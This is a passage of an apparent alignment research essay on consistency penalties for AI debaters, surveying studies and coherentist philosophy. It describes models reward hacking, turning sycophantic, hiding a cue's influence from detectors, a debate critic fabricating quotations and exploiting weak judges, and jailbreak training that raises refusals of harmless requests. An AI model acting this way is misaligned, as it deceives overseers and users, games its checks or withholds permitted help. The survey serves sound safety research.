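Rewarding agreement improved accuracy almost as much as using an answer key did, and Zhang and colleagues found that using two wordings of each question made training more stable. This is good evidence that pressure toward consistency can help a model that is already right more often than wrong. But even with two wordings, a model that answered 0 to every question would get the full reward. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without correct answers works.

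Reversing some of the questions would catch a debater that always says yes, but not one that always favors the patient with more expected years, because that rule gives opposite answers to opposite questions. Against the second debater, the opponent can only look for cases in which the rule has consequences the judge won't accept. As a result, judges will sometimes reject a correct rule because they dislike its consequences.

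### Training models to ignore the audience

Developers have already trained models for consistency to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired ordinary multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. They trained the model to respond to the second version as it had responded to the ordinary question. A second method trained the model's internal activity on the two prompts to match, without directly training the response.

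Training on responses raised the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B resisted the wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, rose from 86.0% to 89.2%. Matching internal activity worked about as well on Gemma (80.1%) but hardly changed Gemini (86.7%). Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than about three percentage points in all four cases.

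Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Training on responses cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on one test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix this. A debater trained to avoid contradictions could similarly learn to say less about everything, including questions it could answer honestly.

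These methods assume that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. The researchers kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the undisguised request, and warned that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, for a total of 602 runs.

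The effect of consistency training depended on the fault. Matching internal activity reduced reward hacking (gaming tests instead of doing the task) in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points. The same method reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and increased it by an average of 19 points. Across all methods, only a quarter of the 174 sycophancy runs showed any improvement. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. The reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, while the sycophantic ones followed a rigid template of validation and praise.

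Consistency accounts for only part of the improvements. When the researchers trained models on their own answers without selecting for agreement or confidence, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs. Sycophancy barely changed, which suggests that the selection caused its increase under consistency training. The researchers had also introduced the faults deliberately, and Llama models that had already been through ordinary training on human feedback showed almost no increase in sycophancy. The study therefore doesn't show that consistency training would harm a typical commercial model, but its training runs do match the payoff table's prediction that a consistent but wrong debater avoids the penalty because its error is stable.

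### Learning what the detector misses

A debater can also keep contradicting itself in ways that the conflict detector misses. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* describes a close parallel. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to give the same response with and without a misleading argument in the prompt. On questions where a misleading cue still changed the model's answer, the trained models mentioned the cue in their reasoning less often than before training. Training had hidden some of the remaining influence instead of removing it, because the responses they learned to copy came from prompts without the cue and so couldn't mention it. A debater might likewise stop referring to the judge's opinions while still choosing its verdicts to suit them.

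Their remedy is to reward only the behavior that needs to change. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. Let $p$ be the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that happen to give the same answer when it is absent. Each response to the version with the cue then earns

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If the model follows the cue 40% of the time and would give that answer 5% of the time anyway, a response that follows it earns $-0.35 \times 0.60 = -0.21$. One that doesn't follow it earns $-0.35 \times (-0.40) = +0.14$. Once the two rates match, both rewards are zero. Nothing in the formula depends on what the model says about the cue.

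On types of cue not included in training, this method reduced cue-following as much as the older one for Llama and more for GPT-OSS. Neither model became less open about those cues overall, but GPT-OSS mentioned its training cue less often. The method also needs far more computing, with 16,384 sampled responses for its 64 training questions, compared with 4,096 training examples for the older method. Still, the results are another reason to compare only a debater's verdicts across judges and leave its explanations out of the reward.

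Developers could also use several detectors and keep one out of training to see which conflicts the debater has learned to hide from the others. Suppose each of three detectors catches 60% of real conflicts and wrongly flags an honest debater 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If any one can trigger the penalty, they catch 94% of conflicts, but the false alarm rate rises to 14%. If two must agree, false alarms fall below 1%, but the detectors catch only 65% of conflicts. In practice, detectors built from similar models will share blind spots, which the debater will learn to exploit during training.

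### What happened when researchers trained debaters

In the largest recent training experiment, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), one model played both Alice, who solved a competition-style math problem, and Bob, who criticized the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted her answer, and Bob's was the rest. For comparison, the team also trained Alice with the judge but no Bob, and with the correct answers instead of a judge.

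| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Including Bob raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, but without Bob, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. Avoiding that decline matters more than a slightly higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

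Debate didn't make Bob honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but his reward depended on Alice losing. Early in training he often conceded, and by the end he rarely did, whatever the instructions said. When the team weakened the judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution. An instruction to be consistent would probably have as little effect as the instruction to be honest, so the penalty has to be part of the reward. If the penalty is added to the opponent's reward, the opponent is likely to make up quotations, which is another reason to keep a written record.

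In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew long and he won almost every debate. The team got good results only by limiting him to 150 words, and acknowledged that this could stop him from explaining a subtle error. Short limits would be a particular problem for consistency checks, since an honest debater may need space to explain why two similar cases differ.

The incentives also taught Alice to ignore bad instructions. When the team told her to give wrong answers, her accuracy still peaked at about the usual level. So on math problems, being right was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. For moral disputes, the payoff table instead assumes that honesty has the lowest win rate. Nobody has measured these rates, and the DeepMind team warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions.

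The team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains why the team tolerates Bob's lies. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob's job is to make that answer as good as possible. On this view, a consistency penalty should apply mainly to Alice's first answers to related questions. Penalizing Bob when he attacks a step in one solution that he accepted in another might also be worthwhile, because it would discourage indiscriminate criticism.

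In a July 2026 research update, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose while exploitation of the judge also grew. They trained Qwen3-30B on easier math problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then denounced it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The results came from a single random seed, so the size of the effects is uncertain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses this group's work.

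Even a basic record of commitments would expose that reversal, since the critic contradicted itself within one debate. The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected so much correct work. This is probably because the training compared several attempts at the same problem, so a correct solution only had to score higher than the wrong ones. Likewise, a detector that often flags honest debaters can still help train debaters toward honesty if it flags dishonest ones more often.

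The critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training in 2026 by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most effective criticisms instead of typical ones made almost no difference. However, the experiment used only 28 problems, and in the DeepMind team's early runs, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. If a fixed critic is enough, a fixed program could ask the related questions, and it wouldn't be rewarded for inventing contradictions.

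Training can also fail to teach the debaters anything. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate, which is meant to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then pursues the one it thinks the estimator has misjudged most, much as the imaginary trader looked for a forecaster's worst prices. In theory, an honest prover gains and a dishonest one loses under certain conditions.

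Guan and Hou used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. Stronger models checked the final claims. In the main experiment, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate with a larger model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

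Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much. They also call the failure structural, not a matter of scale, yet they list the small models and shallow debates among its likely causes. They are right that their results don't refute the theory. But the experiment does show that a consistency penalty can teach a debater something only if the model can produce properly related claims and the checker is reliable enough for the reward to reflect the truth.

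### The missing experiment

None of these experiments penalized a debater in training for contradicting itself across debates, and no published study appears to have done so. Two related studies suggest that such a penalty would make debaters more consistent, but not necessarily more truthful.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play patients, students and chat partners without drifting out of character. An AI judge scored each line for consistency with the assigned character or with earlier lines. When the judge compared lines, a conflict with any earlier line gave the new one a score of zero. Training with such scores reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, but an AI judge also measured that reduction, so the models may partly have learned what such a judge overlooks. The characters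 were fictional, so their consistency had nothing to do with whether what they said was true.

The study closest to moral debate is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers had a model write arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, then judge pairs of its own arguments for quality. Training rewarded the winning arguments. After training, the model's judgments were more consistent when the researchers reordered the material. Two variants of the training produced the same gain but made the model more sycophantic than the main version did. The researchers conclude that training can improve this kind of consistency without improving the moral judgment it is supposed to indicate. Because the training rewarded good arguments and not consistency itself, the study is only indirect evidence about a penalty for inconsistency.

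Researchers could test this directly, starting with math problems whose answers they can check. Alice would solve related problems in separate sessions, such as counting the primes in a range and in each half of it, and would lose reward when her answers contradicted each other. Comparing her accuracy with and without the penalty would show whether it had taught her to count correctly or only made her errors consistent.

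## Whether coherent answers are more likely to be true

If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but it doesn't follow that consistent answers are likely to be right. A judge can ask debaters to explain conflicts in their answers without assuming this, but has to assume it when siding with the more consistent debater.

A short calculation gives the best case for it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a debater has answered a whole set of related questions correctly. Correct answers never conflict. If the debater has made a mistake, its answers conflict with probability $d$. When the judge finds no conflict, the chance that every answer is correct becomes

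$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5(1-d)}=\frac{1}{2-d}.$$

If mistakes lead to a conflict 80% of the time ($d$ = 80%), passing the check raises the chance that an answer is true from 50% to 83%. Consistency is therefore some evidence of truth as long as mistakes sometimes cause conflicts. In forecasting, consistency correlates with accuracy, which suggests that mistakes often do cause conflicts in models that haven't been trained to pass the check. But $d$ is close to zero for a debater that is wrong but consistent, and penalizing inconsistency in training could lower $d$ for other debaters too. If $d$ fell to 10%, passing would raise the chance only to 53%.

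### The accuracy argument

Besides losing money to a clever trader, a forecaster whose probabilities break the rules is less accurate than it could have been, as de Finetti and, in 1998, the philosopher James M. Joyce showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that for every set of probabilities that breaks the rules, there is a set that follows them and is closer to the truth whatever happens, while no set that follows the rules can be improved on in this way. The theorem holds for any continuous measure of accuracy, such as squared error, by which people whose probabilities follow the rules expect their own to score best.

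Suppose a debater gives a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. If the claim is true, the ideal answers are 1 and 0, so the total squared error is $(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.6)^2=0.52$. The total is the same if the claim is false.

| Probabilities of the claim and its negation | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
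| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Answering 0.5 and 0.5 is more accurate than answering 0.6 and 0.6, whether the claim is true or false. The other two consistent pairs are very accurate in one case and very inaccurate in the other, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. If the claim is false, the consistent answers 0.9 and 0.1 have three times the error of 0.6 and 0.6. So the accuracy argument is a reason for a debater to repair its own conflicts, but not a reason for a judge to think a consistent debater is closer to the truth than an inconsistent opponent.

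Making inconsistent answers consistent can also move them away from the evidence. The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and who gives a probability of 0.7 to heads but 0.6 to tails. The consistent answers that have a smaller error than these however the coin lands all put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which contradicts the known chance of 0.7. Keeping heads at 0.7 and lowering tails to 0.3 would give a smaller error on average, 0.42 compared with 0.465 for the nearest consistent answers (0.55 and 0.45). Its error would be larger only if the coin landed tails. Joyce and others have replied to this objection, but the example still shows that someone needs evidence about the coin to know which of the two answers to change.

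### Witnesses who tell the same story

The philosopher C. I. Lewis linked coherence to truth in another way in 1946. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report might be weak evidence alone, but the witnesses would be very unlikely to all tell the same falsehood by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes how Lewis's example became central to the debate over coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs.

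Suppose two witnesses say that John was at the scene of a crime. Each is right 70% of the time about such things, and before they spoke the odds were even. The chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 84\%.$$

A third independent witness would raise the chance that John was there to 93%. But if the second witness copied the first, the chance stays at 70%, because the second report would have been the same whether or not John was there. If the second witness copies half the time, the chance is 75%.

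The 84% depends on the two reports being conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether John was there, learning what one witness said doesn't help us predict what the other will say. Two witnesses who never met could still violate this condition, for example if both saw the same man who looks like John.

Agreement is stronger evidence of truth when there are many possible wrong answers. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, considers a crime with ten equally likely suspects. If two independent witnesses each name the right suspect 70% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random, they both name the culprit 49% of the time and the same innocent person 1% of the time. A suspect they agree on is therefore 98% likely to be guilty. If mistaken witnesses always pick the same innocent person, perhaps because he looks guilty, that probability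 falls to 84%.

Lewis thought that each witness needed some initial credibility. In 1985, the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued instead that enough agreement among independent witnesses could make a story believable even if no single report did. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved BonJour wrong under the standard definitions. If a report alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness must be as likely to make that report when the claim is false as when it is true. A second independent report of the same kind also leaves the probability unchanged. With two witnesses who are right half the time, the calculation above gives $0.25/0.50 = 0.5$, the same probability as before either report.

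Roche replies that BonJour used "lacks credibility" differently, to describe a report that is as likely to be false as true. With ten suspects, a report that raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50% lacks credibility in that sense but is still strong evidence. A second independent report of the same strength would raise the probability to 90%. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche adds that coherentists can accept that individual reports are credible in this sense. This may save BonJour's argument, but it requires the reports to carry information about the crime. If a debater's separate verdicts on transplant patients carried no information about what is right, their coherence wouldn't supply any.

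### Why a more coherent story can be less likely

In 1994, the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out that adding to a set of claims can make it more coherent but less likely to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they can't be more probable, because all three can be true only if the original two are.

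Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this leaves out Rick's report, which is itself evidence. Suppose 1% of the animals in a collection are flightless birds, and 90% of those are penguins. The other 99% are split evenly between flying birds and flightless animals that aren't birds. Each person independently confirms a true statement 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. After Jane and Carl report, the chance that both are right is about 4%. After Rick reports too, the chance that all three are right is about 13%, so the larger set is more probable after his report than the smaller set was before it.

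This reply works because Rick is a separate source. A debater that reconciles two awkward verdicts by adding a new principle has no such source. The principle makes the debater's position more coherent, but it is also another claim that could be false, and it provides no new evidence unless there is some independent reason to accept it.

Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true. Their proofs assume conditions that favor coherence, in which the witnesses are independent, individually credible and equally reliable for both sets. They also assume that the degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who makes them.

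In an invented example that shows how Bovens and Hartmann's proof works, witnesses have confirmed all three claims in each set. Good witnesses confirm 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while poor witnesses confirm 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that all three are true | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that exactly one is false | 0% | 20% |
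| Chance that exactly two are false | 90% | 0% |
| Chance that all three are false | 0% | 70% |
| Chance that all are true, after good witnesses confirm them | 90% | 81% |
| Chance that all are true, after poor witnesses confirm them | 31% | 35% |

A measure that ignores the witnesses must rank the sets the same way in both cases. Ranking Set A as more coherent is wrong when the witnesses are poor, and ranking Set B higher is wrong when they are good. Olsson's proof instead uses two witnesses who make the same claim and varies how probable the claim was beforehand. He concluded that a measure can avoid such counterexamples only by giving the witnesses' agreement the same score regardless of the probabilities.

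Some philosophers accept these results but think coherence is still a useful guide. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures of coherence. Others reject an assumption behind the results. Huemer doubts both the definition of independence and the idea that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. Olsson, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, objects that coherence would lose most of its meaning if the second idea were given up. A third group wants to hold more factors equal when comparing two sets, but holding enough of them equal would make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

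Angere's result supports using coherence as a rule of thumb when judging a debate, but not automatically declaring the debater with the higher coherence score the winner, especially when the debaters chose their claims to raise their scores.

### How many witnesses is a language model?

Copies of one trained model are not independent sources. Asking ten copies the same question averages out random slips, but not the mistakes that came from their shared training. One debater's answers to ten related questions have the same problem. If they all follow from one mistaken principle, they can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

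Using separately trained models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right for only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

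If the witnesses to the ten-suspect crime shared their mistakes at that rate, their agreement would make a suspect 86% likely to be guilty instead of 98%. This still assumes that when one witness is wrong, another is no more likely to be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer to a difficult science question with high confidence. All four models in that comparison missed the same six of the 46 questions, but the sample is too small to estimate how common such errors are.

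Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to two witnesses who are each wrong 30% of the time about a yes-or-no question, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, it makes both wrong with probability $0.09+0.21\rho$ and both right with probability $0.49+0.21\rho$. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

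$$\frac{0.49+0.21\rho}{0.58+0.42\rho}.$$

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for 15 open models using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table combines their average correlations for one type of probe with the 70% witnesses.

| Relation between the two witnesses | Correlation of errors | Chance they are right when they agree |
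|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 84% |
| Like models from different families | 0.26 | 79% |
| Like models from the same family | 0.36 | 77% |
| One copies the other | 1 | 70% |

Choosing models from different families therefore adds only about two percentage points in this example. In the study, both probes in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from one family and 8.9% when they came from two. With another type of probe, mixing families raised the rate slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

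A debate also won't reveal a misconception to the judge if both debaters share it, because neither will think to challenge it.

The study also measured how many shared errors a consistency check can find. One check pairs "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two." It catches a model that accepts both statements but misses one that accepts only the second, which is wrong but consistent. For probes trained on both statements in each pair, contradictions revealed between 5% and 77% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on only one statement, contradictions revealed 20% to 98%. Training on both statements makes a probe more likely to give opposite answers, so more of its remaining errors are consistent.

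### Using coherence to find the truth

Researchers have also tried to use coherence to extract correct answers from a model without an answer key. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaves as truth should. They gave the model pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No," and trained a probe to assign them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimize

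$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is a negation check, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the negation check.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss in contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, suppose the probe sets $p^+$, its probability that "yes" is correct, to 1 and $p^-$, its probability that "no" is correct, to 0 when the question has an even number of words, and does the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on the correct answer.

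The proof shows that such probes exist but leaves open whether training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect which word was there, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice instead, the probes predicted her opinion. The models they tested are old now, but their reason for doubting that more consistency rules would solve the problem doesn't depend on the model. They argued that a language model can represent the beliefs of many different people and political groups, which can be consistent too.

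Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by looking for coherence as well as consistency. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score on

$$U=\alpha\,P-I,$$

where $I$ counts logical inconsistencies and $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing any inconsistency this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

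For example, the model might have to label "lying is more harmless than honesty," "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code," and the reverse of each. Logic only requires the model to label one claim in each pair as true. But someone who says honesty is more harmless than lying will probably also say correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, so one label helps predict the other.

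The table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on labels from this search, from an answer key, or from people. The last column gives the best result for the 2022 method.

| Task | Coherent labels | Supplied labels | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

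This is the best evidence that coherence can lead to correct answers, but logical consistency may have contributed little to the result. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, results on the misconceptions task got only moderately worse. The rule was essential on the task of choosing replies, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label. They concluded that mutual predictability was more important than logical consistency.

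Predictability also explains where the method fails. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the sun has nothing to do with the model's idea of a good poem. The search finds a concept the model already has, so its labels are only as good as that concept. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to trust it, which is that training on a huge amount of text makes a model the best available guide to which patterns are plausible. In Lewis's terms, coherence only amplifies the initial credibility that training supplies.

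Some of the success may have come from how the tests were set up. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task leaked which answers to a question had the same correct label. They also had trouble reproducing the method. In one attempt at choosing replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Much simpler techniques came close to the published results. On math and on choosing replies, taking the model's first guesses, removing the contradictions and training on what remained was almost enough to match them. This suggests that consistency can be more useful than Wen and colleagues thought, at least when the first guesses are fairly good.

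Several of the same researchers then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They didn't run Wen's search, but one of the methods they tested produces similarly accurate labels with less compute. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

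Their last test mixed math solutions with political value statements. A good method would give confident scores to the math solutions and scores near the middle to the value statements, which have no agreed answer. The unsupervised methods scored the value statements about as confidently as the math, even when they scored the math accurately. A debater's moral verdicts could likewise be confident and predictable from one another because they follow a political outlook that the model learned from its training data.

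## Coherent value systems that are wrong

The philosopher Sharon Street describes an "ideally coherent Caligula," a version of the Roman emperor whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, makes no errors of logic and has worked out everything his aim implies. A judge who asked him about a thousand victims would find no contradictions in his answers.

A debater arguing about who should receive an organ transplant can also be consistent and wrong, without having monstrous values. Suppose it holds that an organ should always go to the patient with more expected years of life, and accepts every consequence. It ranks the 30-year-old above the 60-year-old, the patient without a disability above the one who has one, and the professional's child above the manual worker's. When the opponent points out that women live longer than men and that some ethnic groups have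 shorter life expectancies than others, it ranks women first and members of those groups last. Its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded or the judge is replaced, separate copies of it agree, and it never has to retract anything. The judge may find some of the answers appalling, but a rule that only counts conflicts between answers gives that reaction no weight.

### Fewer principles, fewer conflicts

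The debater can stay consistent so easily partly because it has only one principle. Suppose another debater has $k$ principles, and in each case every principle is equally likely to favor either patient, independently of the others. They all favor the same patient with probability $(1/2)^{k-1}$. In the remaining cases, the debater must decide which principle matters more, consistently with its earlier decisions. Even if it fails to do so in only 3% of those cases, the chance of at least one inconsistency becomes substantial over 20 questions.

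| Number of principles | Cases in which they disagree | Chance of at least one slip in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 26% |
| 3 | 75% | 37% |
| 4 | 88% | 41% |

These figures don't depend on whether the principles are right. A debater with four sound principles would lose points in about two debates out of five, while Caligula would never lose any. The judge could tolerate more conflicts from debaters with more principles, but then a debater could list extra principles just to be allowed more conflicts.

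Scientists also have good reason to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. A curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points, so a simple curve that passes through them is more impressive. But a penalty for inconsistency only checks the debater's answers against each other, so the expected-years debater benefits from its simplicity without having to match any judgment that people make about patients.

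The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that morality can't be reduced to one principle. He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Each duty always counts, but none always outweighs the others, and no formula ranks them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise to help the victims of an accident, but not merely to do slightly more good elsewhere. If Ross was right, a debater that argues from a single principle is consistent because it ignores most of what matters morally.

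Some pluralists add that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose a debater can't say whether a 30-year-old with more years to gain has a stronger claim than a 60-year-old who has suffered longer. Doctors then discover that the 30-year-old would live one month longer than they had thought. The extra month strengthens her claim slightly but still doesn't seem to settle the matter. If the two claims had been exactly equal, any improvement would have broken the tie.

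A program that recorded "neither" as "equal" would report a contradiction. A pluralist would call this a false alarm, because the debater never said the claims were equal. The program could accept "not comparable" as a separate answer, but a tailoring debater could then give that answer whenever a comparison was awkward.

In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, by which they mean unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes the appropriate response. Unresolved inconsistency is easier to accept in desires than in verdicts, since a surgeon with one organ can reasonably want both of two patients to have it but can give it to only one.

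### When several principles are really one bias

The pluralist's reply doesn't show that every extra principle deserves respect. In the trolley cases, many people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man, and a pluralist might explain the difference by a special duty not to use force. Peter Singer, quoted in the philosopher Carl Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives an evolutionary explanation instead. Our ancestors could kill someone by pushing, so people evolved a strong emotional response to it, but trolleys are too recent to have produced one. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

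A surgeon who favors a patient she has met over one she hasn't may think she is following a duty of care when she is only reacting to familiarity. A debater that turned her reaction into a principle would make a bias look justified.

But explanations of this kind can undermine simple theories too. Evolution can also explain why people think suffering is bad, a judgment Singer's own utilitarianism depends on. A more useful test is whether a supposed duty survives changes that nobody thinks should matter. If it appears or disappears with the order of the cases, as some philosophers' trolley judgments did, the judge has reason to doubt it. If it persists, and people still endorse it after learning where it came from, the judge should be slow to dismiss it just to make a theory simpler.

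### Can coherence justify a moral view?

The best-known case for coherence in ethics comes from John Rawls, who named the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Knight explains, a person starts with considered judgments, made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. They then look for principles that explain these judgments, and revise either the principles or the judgments where the two conflict.

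Matching principles to one's first opinions produces only a narrow equilibrium. Rawls wanted a wide one, in which any judgment can be revised and the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as human psychology.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an earlier article on the same subject, gives an example close to the transplant dispute. Many people first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some come to accept age rationing under certain conditions after considering Norman Daniels's point that everybody ages but people don't change race. They give up a judgment because of an argument, even though their original views didn't contradict each other.

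Daniels also guarded against circular reasoning by requiring that a background theory have some support apart from the judgments it is supposed to back up. Suppose a debater defends its verdict on the 30-year-old with a theory of fairness over whole lives. If the debater's only reason for believing the theory is that it produces this verdict, the theory is consistent with the verdict but adds no support for it.

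Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the judgments people feel sure of are the ones that deserve belief. Both he and R. M. Hare held that making such judgments agree can't justify them, since, in the encyclopedia's words, "coherent fictions are still only fictions." In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave an extreme case. Someone might judge, calmly and with full information, that morality requires killing people at random. This judgment would meet Rawls's conditions, which concern how a person arrives at a judgment and don't limit its content.

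Knight replies that the critics neglect the process. A view that has been tested against every relevant argument has more in its favor than one that covers a few cases and has never been tested against an objection. If someone still believes in random killing at the end, the fault may lie with the person, just as a committed creationist can outwardly follow scientific procedure and reach an absurd result. This is a reasonable defense of the method as advice to a reasonable person, but it helps a judge less, because the judge sees only a debater's finished position and doesn't know whether it began with reasonable judgments.

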